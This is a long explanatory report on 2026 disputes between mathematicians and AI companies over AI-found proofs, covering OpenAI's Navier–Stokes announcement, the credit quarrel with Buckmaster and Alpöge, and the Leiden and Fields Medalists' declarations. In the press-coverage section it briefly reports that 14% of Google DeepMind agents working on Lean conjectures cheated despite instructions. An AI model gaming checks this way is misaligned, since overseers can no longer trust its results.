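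*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) found no evidence that OpenAI had trained the model on the private work, but there is no public evidence that it hadn't, either. OpenAI's concession seems to mean that it had not ruled out the possibility, rather than that it knew of a case. Still, the company could have addressed the question on September 6, when Buckmaster asked it twice. Notebookcheck reported that the mathematician Andreas Thom had earlier made a similar complaint. He had asked OpenAI about both training and direct access, and thought that its one-line denial covered only direct access.

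### Whether the proof copies the earlier work

Bubeck told reporters on September 8, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." He said that the model had solved Euler by a totally different method from Alpöge and Buckmaster's. Scientific American wrote that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, however, followed a method similar to theirs. eChai Ventures attributed this comparison to Bubeck, but the magazine's reporter made it in his own words. Altman wrote that the approaches "appear to be different".

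Altman has the stronger case regarding the papers released on September 7. The waves become singular in those papers' cascades, whereas the core becomes singular in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes flow. The shared ingredients, a smooth force and more and more corrections near the singularity, go back to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose papers were public.

The pair's unpublished work is more troublesome for OpenAI. On the evening of the announcement, Alpöge wrote that the proof looked closer to "another euler blowup proof we had". He and Buckmaster had been making puns on "smooth criminale" for that proof, almost certainly referring to the Craik–Criminale waves in their later unforced Euler paper. In that paper, they stated that the unpublished proof had the same mechanism as OpenAI's Euler proof. OpenAI had stressed that its proofs "differ significantly" from the pair's work and that even the Euler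 theorems were different, but it could compare them only with the work the pair had released.

If Buckmaster and Alpöge are right, the resemblance is in the result that OpenAI gave its Navier–Stokes agents. Buckmaster also says that all their drafts went into Codex. To show copying, one would still have to establish that the draft predates OpenAI's Euler result, which came on September 3 at the earliest, that it was in a session OpenAI could use for training, and that the model learned the mechanism from it and not from the literature. Craik and Criminale's work and the cascades were public, and two teams using strong models on the same sources could well arrive at the same idea.

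Copying also couldn't account for all of OpenAI's Euler theorem, because the pair's unpublished proof used a force and OpenAI's did not. The pair released their own unforced proof only in November. At most, the agents could have taken a mechanism from the draft and then worked out how to use it without a force. The Week summarized Tufekci as reporting that the pair say OpenAI "ripped off" their unpublished work. That charge is much stronger than the one in Buckmaster's statement, and the public evidence doesn't support it.

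A simpler complaint about credit can be checked without access to OpenAI's servers. Buckmaster credited Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas that made his line of attack possible, but OpenAI's announcement named neither of them, mentioning only "substantial work by mathematicians and AI researchers". One anonymous commenter on Woit's post thought that Buckmaster had also treated them poorly, and should have worked with them instead of "outgunning them" with AI. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that he and Córdoba would have liked to reach the result themselves, but that he was "very happy" for Buckmaster.

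### Woit's proposal

Woit wanted anyone who proves a theorem with AI agents to follow a rule from experimental science and explain in detail how they used the agents, in addition to giving the proof. For Navier–Stokes, he asked OpenAI to publish which agents it had used, what data they were trained on, and what prompts it had given them and when. Others could then learn the methods, judge priority, and distinguish results that took human insight from those that came from typing in the problem.

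Several commenters objected. One pointed out that nobody asks human mathematicians to document where an idea came from, and that a proof checked by computer is already more reproducible than most mathematics. Another doubted that anyone could repeat the run without the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which OpenAI keeps private. Woit answered that he wanted mathematicians to know what the new tools do so they could decide how to deal with them, and that he was not asking for reproducibility. That is a good answer, and this case adds a narrower reason to ask, because a human author can say whose draft they read, while a model's training may leave no usable record of it.

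A different commenter complained that Alpöge had himself announced results obtained with Claude, including one on the Jacobian conjecture, without releasing prompts or transcripts. If that is true, Woit's rule would apply to Alpöge as well as OpenAI.

The dated prompts on Woit's list would show when OpenAI first tried the forced problem and whether anyone suggested a method. OpenAI could easily release them, since it had already offered to show them to the pair. Training data would be much harder to obtain because no company is likely to publish all of it, and Woit conceded that priority questions involving it would be challenging. But an independent auditor could search the data for passages matching the pair's drafts, even after OpenAI had removed the names. A match would prove that the model had been trained on the draft. To learn whether the draft had made a difference, OpenAI would have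 to retrain the model without it and repeat the run.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which formed to advise OpenAI on releasing such results, also called for the details behind them in a statement that Woit added to his post. The group went further than Woit by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use.

No inquiry, audit or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute may eventually have to examine who deserves credit for the proof, but its rule about earlier insights concerns published ones and may not cover a draft in a Codex session.

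## Complaints against AI companies before September 2026

OpenAI had clashed with mathematicians before its quarrel with Buckmaster. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalled that some of the company's researchers drew a backlash in October 2025 by touting mathematical breakthroughs from GPT-5. Both the results and the objections became much stronger from May 2026.

### The unit distance announcement

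On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture on the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős found that a more finely spaced grid does slightly better, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. More precisely, for every ε > 0, the number of pairs should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed ε by building a highly symmetric lattice in a higher-dimensional space and flattening it onto the plane.

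OpenAI released remarks by nine mathematicians with the result. One of them, Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning.

Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard told the magazine that the literature contained very similar ideas that the model had not credited. If a human had known of them and left them out, she said, "that would be professional malpractice." She also contributed written remarks, in which she warned that the announcement did not show how often AI had wrongly claimed a proof.

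Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University who writes the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, thought the nine had wasted an opportunity to address the wider backlash against AI. In *About that Erdős problem*, he gave most credit to Victor Wang, who had asked about the "implicit social contract" between mathematicians and AI companies. The model had probably used papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Wang wondered whether the three had ever imagined that an AI would use their work to produce headline results, possibly with large sums of money at stake. OpenAI was then preparing to go public.

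### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) appeared on June 2, thirteen days after the unit distance announcement, but it was not a response to the announcement. Work on it began in September 2025 at a conference at Leiden University, which brought together about 60 people from ten countries. Sixteen of them, including Harris, spent the next eight months on the text, with Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology leading the project. The group included computer scientists and historians as well as mathematicians. Close dates alone do not establish a cause, and this also applies to the three days between September 8 and September 11.

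The drafters named five threats:

- AI produces plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, which puts reviewers under growing pressure. Formal code has this problem too.
- Models trained on published work often repeat its ideas without citing it. Many also rely on data that companies obtained by exploiting licences or violating copyright.
- Jobs, funding and recognition may start to favour the use of AI for its own sake. This would hurt researchers who have no access to the best systems or object to the companies that own them.
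- Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper, before other mathematicians can evaluate them.
- Mathematicians may lose control of their own subject if people choose problems because AI can solve them, and some understanding may be lost for good.

The drafters' requests to companies were more modest. They wanted companies that work with mathematicians to let employees speak openly about company policy and to meet at least the standards that mathematicians expect of one another, which include disclosing the use of AI, actively trying to find and credit earlier work, and publishing in peer-reviewed venues. The drafters could not enforce any of this, and they acknowledged that mathematicians have no say in corporate decisions. They also urged governments to regulate the industry and professional societies to oppose training on authors' work without consent.

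Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden and one of the drafters, considered the appeal to companies the most important part. Ochigame said in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that companies were using the work of mathematicians who had never intended to contribute to AI.

The International Mathematical Union endorsed this earlier declaration. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) reported more than 2,100 signatures by June 11 and named Terence Tao and Peter Scholze among the supporters. Both later signed the Fields Medalists' declaration.

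### Ten results from Astra

On August 1, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which it said an internal version of Astra, its next major model, had found. The manuscripts totaled 249 pages. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the Lean files for all ten did not contain "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in a Lean proof. The arguments that followed were therefore mostly about credit and publicity, and rarely about whether the theorems were true.

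OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000 at the public price of its Sol model, or about $200 per result. The tokens for Navier–Stokes a month later would have cost $6.5 million at Astra's price. The $2,000 seems to exclude the later work of preparing the manuscripts, which people did with the model's help, and the model's translation of the proofs into Lean. OpenAI also described the ten results as "a selection" and did not say how many other problems the model had tried, the same gap Wood had pointed out in May.

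OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* originally said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Specialists soon objected, and Scientific American reported their complaints on August 6 in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University complained about the result on sphere packing, the problem of how much of a space equal balls can fill without overlapping. In high dimensions nobody knows the answer, so mathematicians try to prove upper limits, and OpenAI's model proved a lower one than any known before. The model's proof depends on an argument that Miller and a collaborator published in 2016, but OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own. "They are running roughshod over the work of others," Miller said. He called the practice deliberate and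 systematic, and said it pointed to research misconduct.

Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge raised a different problem with the result on groups. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is called sofic if shuffles of a finite set of objects can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. Mikhail Gromov asked in 1999 whether every group is sofic, and OpenAI's model constructed one that is not. Fournier-Facio and his colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

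Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these sources in the paper, and he blamed "the big PR machine" for an announcement that made the field look stalled. Most readers would not have guessed from it that two fairly recent papers supplied the ideas for the key step, though OpenAI could have replied that it had said only that there was no progress "on the main result", since nobody had yet found a non-sofic group. Tasmin Chu pointed out in *Mathematicians need to act* that there had also been progress on the closely related Aldous–Lyons conjecture, which four mathematicians had disproved only two years earlier.

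OpenAI changed the wording of its announcement. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians" and would make small updates to the paper that week. Mathematicians often add missing references after posting a paper, but they seldom announce ten breakthroughs to the press before the relevant specialists have had a chance to read the work.

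Miller's complaint about the missing credit is convincing, but his charge of misconduct goes beyond the published evidence. The model may have reproduced his argument without anyone at OpenAI recognizing it, which would be careless rather than deliberate. The Leiden Declaration held human authors responsible for complete and accurate citations whatever tools they used, so by its standard OpenAI was at fault either way. In its announcement, OpenAI expressed "deep respect" for the Leiden signatories but took responsibility only for the correctness of the proofs.

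### Thom's ChatGPT sessions

For months, Thom and a colleague in Dresden had used ChatGPT to work on the expander matching problem and on extensions of his research with Gábor Kun, his co-author on the 2019 paper. Shortly after August 1, Thom emailed Mark Sellke and Sébastien Bubeck at OpenAI to ask whether the model had drawn on these conversations. He later called Sellke's one-line denial unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) summarized his three posts on Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians.

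Thom had two reasons for suspicion. He did not turn off the setting that lets OpenAI train on his chats until June 29, so OpenAI could have trained on the earlier ones. He was also surprised that the model took the same route as he had, because most researchers had expected a non-sofic group to come from methods based on quantum games. However, the model could have learned the route from his public paper with Kun, which weakens the second reason. Thom does not claim to have proof, and has asked OpenAI to explain the basis for its denial.

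In *No. 025* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, Torres (2026) passed on a report that the ChatGPT sessions were with Kun himself. This is probably a mix-up, since Notebookcheck and The CyberSec Guru's *Did OpenAI’s Group Theory Breakthrough Come From a Mathematician’s Private ChatGPT Conversations?* both describe the other user as a Dresden colleague and mention Kun separately. The press did not cover Thom's complaint until the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement, so it probably played little part in the public argument in August.

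### How Tao's view changed

Tao had been friendlier to AI companies than most of these critics. In March 2026 he appeared with OpenAI's Mark Chen in a video for the OpenAI Forum. In the video, a speaker from OpenAI said people were turning to research mathematics because models had reached gold-medal level in school competitions and the company had "run out of these human-written benchmarks". The speaker added that the real ambition was to advance science.

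The same month, Tao told a conference that AI was "ready for primetime" in mathematics because it "saves more time than it wastes". OpenAI Academy's *Terence Tao* (2026) contrasted this with his verdict in September 2024 that using an OpenAI model felt like advising a mediocre graduate student. He now used AI to search the literature, write code, make plots and test ideas he would otherwise have thought too far-fetched. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) presented AI as a natural development of earlier human tools.

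By July, Tao's tone was darker. In a public lecture on July 24 at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, he spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices" (Howlett, 2026, *The summer AI ate math*). A few days earlier, Anthropic's Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, another long-standing problem.

Tao asked his audience to assume that AI would soon do a reasonable share of mathematical work, and to consider what mathematicians wanted from it. He divided problem solving into stages. Someone finds a proof and verifies it, others explain and digest it, the community accepts it, and eventually it reaches the textbooks, where engineers and physicists can use it. AI is good at finding and verifying proofs, but it can produce a 100,000-line proof that nobody understands, not even the people who prompted it. Such a proof is unlikely to reach the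 later stages. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) quotes him as saying that mathematicians used to let outcomes speak for themselves, which worked until "we figured out a way to automate outcomes without process".

He also proposed that anyone who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it. Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026) recommended this rule to the university's teachers. On August 17 he published *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on the lecture.

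Tao's worry about AI changed between March and July, though he was no less impressed with it. In March he worried about polished arguments that hide a mistake, and he recommended Lean as the remedy. In July he worried about correct proofs that nobody understands, which Lean does not help with. The accounts also differ partly because OpenAI published the March one and had reason to stress his enthusiasm. In July he still expected mathematicians to use AI in some parts of their work, and he wanted them to make the rules themselves and "not let external actors define those for us".

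### The Association for Human Mathematics

Other mathematicians wanted to stop cooperating with the companies altogether. Chu, a doctoral student at Caltech, wrote *Mathematicians need to act* after learning of the Astra results. Chu had a promising strategy for a proof. A human rival who heard about it would need three to six months to carry it out, Chu estimated, but a leading model might do it for about $200. This would give mathematicians a reason to keep their ideas secret. The companies still depended on mathematicians to check proofs and lend prestige, so Chu urged mathematicians to refuse jobs, unpaid checking, free subscriptions and partnerships.

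On August 12, Harris wrote in Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip* that many colleagues at a conference in Utah used AI in moderation but almost everyone disliked the AI industry. Max Weinreich, a specialist in algebraic dynamics, had written a case for "total opposition" to AI in mathematics and was due to lecture on it on September 11, the day of the Fields Medalists' declaration. Harris had also heard from two sources that a second declaration was in preparation, "much more critical of AI" than the one from Leiden. He could not confirm the rumour and did not connect it with Fields Medalists. An unnamed colleague had approached him about a way to promote critical views within the profession.

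Meanwhile, OpenAI was seeking mathematicians' support. It offered 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models and invited several senior mathematicians to a meeting at its offices. On August 11 it filmed a discussion between Bubeck and three mathematicians for the OpenAI Forum (2026).

The Association for Human Mathematics probably began organizing before OpenAI's announcement. Its stated goal is to protect mathematics and mathematicians "from the jaws of AI companies". The notice announcing it, *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026), reached the blog Proofs and Prompts on September 11, three days after OpenAI's announcement. The notice gives no founding date and doesn't mention Navier–Stokes, but the association already had a website, a communications group, agreed pledges and plans for working groups on teaching, hiring and journals, which is a lot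 to arrange in three days.

Members of the Association for Human Mathematics publicly pledge not to publish mathematical texts generated by AI and not to provide commercial AI companies with "technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity", according to the association's *Members* page. The second pledge would have ruled out the remarks that the nine mathematicians gave OpenAI in May. A third, optional pledge is not to use AI in research at all. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) reported that 654 of the association's 1,008 members had taken it by October 21. About a third had not, so membership is a better measure of hostility to the companies than of refusal to use AI.

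### What was in print by August 31

The Navier–Stokes announcement cannot have been the origin of the main themes in the Fields Medalists' declaration. At least four had appeared in print by the end of August:

- **Mathematics as a benchmark.** In June the Leiden drafters objected to the use of mathematical tasks as "metrics for the general reasoning capacities of commercial products". A commenter on Harris's August post, who had worked on mathematics at Google, called it a misconception that the leading laboratories wanted to "solve math" as a marketing gimmick.
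- **Harm to future research.** The Fields Medalists warned that solving problems for benchmarks "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas", in a passage quoted by Torres. Chu had given a concrete example in August. AI is best at the manageable problems on which doctoral students learn to do research, and if it solves them all, beginners may have nothing left that they can publish.
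- **Attribution.** Wood raised it in May, the Leiden drafters in June and Miller in August. Only Miller spoke of plagiarism of his own work.
- **Haste.** The Leiden drafters complained that companies sought publicity "on market timelines", before mathematicians could evaluate the results. Fournier-Facio's criticism of the Astra announcement was a specific case of this.

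## From the announcement to the declaration, September 8 to 11

OpenAI announced its proof around noon, New York time, on Tuesday, September 8. Buckmaster's statement about the calls of September 6 had been online for about twelve hours by then, so the company had to answer an accusation on the day it presented its result. The Fields Medalists published their declaration on Friday, September 11.

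### How OpenAI released the proof

OpenAI briefed reporters on a call, published a long post on its website and summarized the run on X. The website post opened with links to the 166-page paper and the Lean files, followed by sections on the problem, the result, the agents' run, "concurrent work", and "progress and responsibility". Giving other people's work its own section was a change from August, when specialists complained that the announcement of ten results made their fields look stalled. The paper's title page, however, lists "OPENAI" as the only author.

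Reporters heard about OpenAI's proof before they could see it. The main point of The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* was that Buckmaster and Alpöge had released Lean code that anyone could check, while OpenAI had so far only described its result on a call. The article also gave a reason to want the files, reporting that Google DeepMind had set 100 agents to work on 71 conjectures written in Lean and that 14% of the agents cheated even though DeepMind had told them not to.

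That criticism was soon out of date. The same day, Metz reported in the New York Times that OpenAI had released the paper and the Lean proof. The Straits Times also ran his story, as *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026), and had it online by 2:46 p.m. New York time. Companies often brief the press shortly before they publish, which would explain the gap.

OpenAI said it sought publicity to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. The Next Web pointed out that this message also had commercial value, because the company was preparing to go public and investors were already arguing about what AI companies were worth. The same post could inform the public and impress investors. OpenAI also said that it did not intend to claim the $1 million, which was a small sum for the company compared with the several million dollars it had already spent on the run.

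### How the press covered it

General newspapers led with the achievement. Metz called the announcement a clear sign that AI was changing the highest levels of mathematics, and quoted Bubeck's description of the proof as "a spectacular culmination" of a year of progress. He brought up Buckmaster only after covering the equations, the prize, Tao's objections and the work of the agents. He reported only that Buckmaster had been exploring similar research with someone at Anthropic and that OpenAI denied having seen any of it, and did not mention the calls. The Straits Times placed an AI-generated summary above the story, and the summary left Buckmaster out.

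The BBC's headline was "OpenAI says it cracked 90-year-old maths problem in 88 hours", and the Belgian newspaper Le Soir had a similar one. Both appear in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay dated September 10 and signed "A worried Belgian researcher". The researcher complained that such articles mentioned the dispute only briefly, and that uninformed readers would remember only that an AI model had solved a famous problem.

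Science and technology reporters gave the quarrel more space from the first day. Quanta Magazine wrote below its headline that the result was "not without controversy". Scientific American used the phrase "swirl of controversy" in its headline, and Axios wrote that the credit dispute had overshadowed the solution. TechCrunch reported the same day on Buckmaster's charge that OpenAI had fought dirty. At 6:27 p.m. in New York, Semafor reported the proof, "although not without drama", and Willison wrote on his blog that day that accusations of "skulduggery" somewhat overshadowed the discovery.

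The coverage became a story about credit within hours, but the dispute predated the announcement, and its prominence depended more on the outlet than on when the story ran. By Wednesday afternoon, *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) had put the dispute in the headline of a magazine for general readers of science. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* opened its headline with the accusation and put the word "solution" in quotation marks.

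Both sides hardened their positions. Buckmaster had said in his written statement that he was accusing nobody. The Chinese outlet The Paper later quoted him as saying that there was no evidence OpenAI had used his data, but that the method of its proof and the order of events strongly suggested it had. He also said everyone was afraid of OpenAI. OpenAI had conceded on Tuesday that it could not rule out an influence through training, but now insisted that his Codex prompts could not have affected the system at all. The Paper's report, republished in 华尔街见闻's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*, gives no reason for the change. OpenAI's two statements are hard to reconcile unless it had checked its training data in the meantime.

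### What mathematicians said before the declaration

Some of the first reactions were warm. Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, was pleased that it had been solved. Even Buckmaster called AI's progress in mathematics "a Deep Blue-Kasparov moment", after the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Tao was less pleased. He told Metz that famous problems are "lighthouses" that attract the efforts of human scientists, and that the effort of solving them is often what teaches people something. He compared an AI system that solves them to a machine that lifts your weights at the gym, which doesn't make you any stronger. He also compared OpenAI to a wilderness guide who finds a path to a hidden waterfall. The path has some value, he said, but once people are shown it, they take it and spend less time looking for others.

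The two comparisons are different objections. The gym comparison is about the person who would have done the work, and it would hold even if the machine's proof were perfectly clear. The waterfall comparison is about everyone who comes later, and it would also apply to a proof found by a human, because any first proof makes people less eager to look for a second. Tao's complaint is stronger against AI because a person who finds a proof has usually explored many related ideas along the way and can tell others about them.

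On Wednesday, September 9, the discussion turned to what OpenAI had established. Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley and the Technical University of Berlin, wrote on LinkedIn that a Lean check "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit" or show that the process of discovery was fair. The same day, Manlio De Domenico published an essay titled "AI did not officially solve Navier-Stokes. Yet." Torres collected both reactions in his newsletter. De Domenico's title was correct with respect to the prize, because the institute's two-year waiting period normally starts only when the solution appears in a refereed publication, and OpenAI had so far only posted its proof online.

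The Belgian researcher objected mainly that the title page names "OPENAI" as the only author, so a reader cannot tell where the strategy came from, which intermediate steps mattered, or what the company's researchers and the agents each did. The researcher contrasted this with Buckmaster's statement, which traces the ideas from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa through his own work with Alpöge and the models they used. The criticism of the paper is fair, although OpenAI's post described some of what its staff did in the run.

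Mathematicians at Caltech had published an open letter against an OpenAI-sponsored mathematics event that they thought could seriously damage the mathematical community. They wrote that AI companies announce that a model has solved a difficult problem, then leave mathematicians to verify, correct and sometimes refute the solution without pay, credit or acknowledgement. On Thursday, September 10, OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship. Dan Roberts, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company realized that rapid progress in mathematics would be disruptive and wanted to talk more with mathematicians.

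The Association for Human Mathematics also launched that week. Howlett reported that its organizers had been working on it since before the Navier–Stokes news. Naomi Sweeting of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told him that sentiment against the relationship between mathematicians and AI companies had "been building for a while now".

### Tao and "that infamous advertisement"

In June, the news agency AFP reported in The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had posted a video the week before in which Tao praised the potential of its products for research. Michael Harris told AFP that Tao was "a very generous person" who gives an enormous amount to mathematics, but that this was "not healthy".

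On September 9, a day after OpenAI's announcement, Tao returned to the subject in a comment on his blog. According to Howlett, who quotes the comment, Tao looked back with conflicted emotions on "that infamous advertisement", probably the video from late May. Tao wrote that the situation had become much worse since then. He thought AI companies increasingly cared about winning a race to build "extremely powerful, autonomous AI technologies", whether or not society benefited.

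The comment shows what one signer was thinking two days before the declaration. He wrote it under his September 7 post on Alpöge and Buckmaster's results, so the week's events were clearly on his mind. But the passages Howlett quotes are about a race among companies and a decline over months.

### Who signed and how the text came about

Tao posted the declaration on his blog at 1:27 p.m. New York time on Friday, September 11, and announced it on Mastodon about twelve minutes later (Tao 2026). The medalists had also given it its own website, where others could add their names. Le Monde published a French version the same day under a headline about the deeply diverging goals of AI companies and mathematicians, and James Maynard of Oxford, one of the signers, gave a brief video interview.

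The Economist had an article ready too, which Tao described on Mastodon as announcing the declaration. It seems to be the article that reappeared the next day as Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* (2026), with a photograph of Buckmaster and a caption saying that OpenAI appeared to have "gazumped" him and Alpöge. The subheading gives the number of medalists as 24. The simplest explanation is that The Economist saw the list before the last person signed. If so, the medalists were still collecting signatures when they first showed the text to journalists.

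The signers' medals span 48 years, but most are recent. The International Mathematical Union chose 20 medalists from 2006 to 2022, and 17 of them signed. The other three were Akshay Venkatesh, Grigori Perelman, who had refused the medal, and Maryam Mirzakhani, who had died in 2017. Yu Deng was the only one of the July 2026 medalists to sign, and only seven signers won their medals before 2000. Timothy Gowers, a 1998 medalist, decided not to sign and later explained why.

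Tao, Deng and Pierre-Louis Lions have all worked on the equations of fluids or closely related ones. Most of the others work in fields such as number theory, algebra, geometry and probability, and the Navier–Stokes proof did not affect their research. Some had reasons for concern in their own fields. Maryna Viazovska, for example, won her medal for work on sphere packing, the subject of one of the disputed results that OpenAI published in August.

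Tao wrote that the text "grew out of discussions between ourselves over the last week", without saying who began them or who wrote the first draft. He regretted that there had been no time for wider consultation of the kind that preceded the Leiden Declaration, but said the medalists had decided that the situation was too urgent to wait. The Leiden Declaration had taken eight months to draft, according to Ganapathy's *Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics*, a letter asking colleagues for signatures.

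The declaration's wording offers some clues to its drafting. On September 7 Tao had called solving problems a proxy for understanding, and the declaration calls it "only a tool and proxy". The declaration also uses the word "lighthouses", as Tao had in his interview with Metz. Its image of nurturing ideas is older. When the Leiden Declaration came out, the University of Edinburgh published a supporter's remark that mathematical ideas, "like children, must be nurtured". In September the medalists wrote that students and ideas were their most precious resources, "and these we nurture with great care". Tao may have drafted parts of the text, or the signers may simply have used phrases already circulating among mathematicians.

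### What the medalists argued

The title borrows a word from AI safety research, where an AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. The medalists apply the word to the companies, whose goals they call "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians.

The medalists begin by acknowledging that, over the last few months, language models have become able to solve major open problems in many fields. They object to the companies using such problems as a benchmark, because they think this harms mathematics and the people who do it.

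The next step is to explain what famous problems are for. Mathematicians want to understand the basic structures of shapes, numbers and natural phenomena, and that understanding is hard to measure. Famous problems help because, in the past, solving one almost always required new ideas. Others then studied these ideas in talks and discussions and simplified them, until a student could learn them from a textbook. A few became tools for everyone, sometimes centuries later.

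A solved problem was therefore good evidence of better understanding, though never the same thing. The medalists argue that AI can now solve problems without improving anyone's understanding. If a model produces a correct proof from which nobody learns anything, the problem comes off the list, but its solution is no longer evidence that mathematicians understand more. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being useful once people make it their target.

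The medalists go further and claim that such proofs can do harm. They fear that producing ever more true-or-false answers could destroy the "fertile ground" for new ideas. By their account, mathematicians often give students problems more to build their skills than to get the answers. A machine that supplies the answers removes the reason to do the work without teaching those skills.

They then object that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time for a proper write-up, for isolating what is new in the method or for citing earlier work, and that this raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". They also point out that ideas from AI depend on mathematicians who are willing to develop them and fit them into the rest of the subject. Without such mathematicians, the ideas would "never become fully alive", and the chain by which mathematicians pass on what they know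 would break.

Finally, the medalists extend the argument beyond mathematics. In many professions, people spend years on work that yields a product and also teaches them to understand the subject and ask new questions. If AI systems that companies built on earlier human work can deliver the product directly, people may stop learning this way without anyone having decided that they should. The medalists acknowledge that AI could also deepen and speed up mathematical study. They think that whether it helps or destroys the field will depend largely on the people who control it.

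The medalists ask mathematicians, companies and society to address these issues urgently, but they do not request specific actions. The Leiden Declaration had included separate requests to companies, governments and professional societies, and members of the Association for Human Mathematics sign pledges. In *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), a Korean news report of September 13, the social scientist Han Woo Park praised the medalists for insisting that authors disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for citations, but those demands come from the Leiden Declaration. A week of private discussion among 25 people may have been long enough to agree on the problems but not on remedies.

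### Whether the announcement caused the declaration

The declaration followed the announcement by three days, which makes a connection look obvious. Tao's phrase "over the last week" fits this timing loosely. A literal week would begin on September 4, when OpenAI had no proof and the public had only heard rumours. The table shows how long before Tao's blog post each of the week's events happened, using New York time.

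| Event | Date | Time before Tao's post |
|---|---|---|
| A widely read prediction that Anthropic would announce a solution by Claude | September 4 | 7 days |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster's papers, with Buckmaster's statement | September 7, just before midnight | about 3½ days |
| OpenAI's announcement | September 8, around noon | about 3 days |
| OpenAI's withdrawal from the Caltech event | September 10 | 1 day |

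People often use "the last week" to mean "since Monday or so", in which case the discussions could have started with the announcement. If they began on the Friday or over the weekend, OpenAI's announcement cannot have started them, though it could still have persuaded the medalists to publish. Navier–Stokes may have prompted the discussions even if they began that early, because the rumours of September 4 were about the same problem.

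The medalists' haste is better evidence than the date that OpenAI's announcement prompted the declaration. Nothing in its nine paragraphs had a deadline, and the trend the medalists described would have been just as real in October, after a proper consultation. They had issued no joint statement after Tao spoke of a crisis at the International Congress in July, or after specialists protested against OpenAI's ten results in August. In September they gave up consultation, which they admitted was a loss, to publish within days. The most likely reason is that so many people were reading about AI and mathematics that week. The medalists may also have feared that more such announcements would follow.

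The Economist's headline that top mathematicians "are outraged by OpenAI's methods" is weaker evidence than it looks, because an editor chose those words and the signers wrote nothing of the kind in their text. However, Tao linked to the article twice without objecting to the headline, so he presumably did not find it badly wrong.

The passage on rushed announcements could also be about Navier–Stokes. OpenAI published three days after its agents found the proof, and mathematicians had the quarrel over credit in mind. But they had complained about haste and missing citations all summer, most recently over the ten results from Astra, and the medalists wrote about "these solutions" in the plural. If the passage had appeared in late August, readers would have taken it to be about Astra.

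The rest of the declaration gives even less support to a single cause. The medalists name neither OpenAI nor Navier–Stokes, and they twice refer to what has happened in recent months. They could have published the same text on August 31, before the announcement. They may have left out the names for diplomatic reasons, since it would have been harder to get 25 people to sign a text accusing one company over a disputed affair. But diplomacy doesn't explain why the declaration's themes are ones that several signers had taken up before the announcement.

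Tao is the clearest case. On September 4, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Lausson's *Pour le salut de la discipline, des problèmes de maths devraient être* (2026) reported Tao's proposal to put some categories of problems off limits to AI. Tao wanted to avoid destroying the "ecosystem" in which future mathematicians learn their trade, and the declaration expresses the same worry when it refers to "fertile ground". In June, Universiteit Leiden (2026) reported that Peter Scholze had called the Leiden Declaration "a wonderful declaration". In October, Hugo Duminil-Copin criticized OpenAI for a mass release of proofs, which he feared would discourage young researchers, according to IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026). His criticism is consistent with the declaration's warning about mass production, but he made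 it a month later about a different event, so it can't show why he signed.

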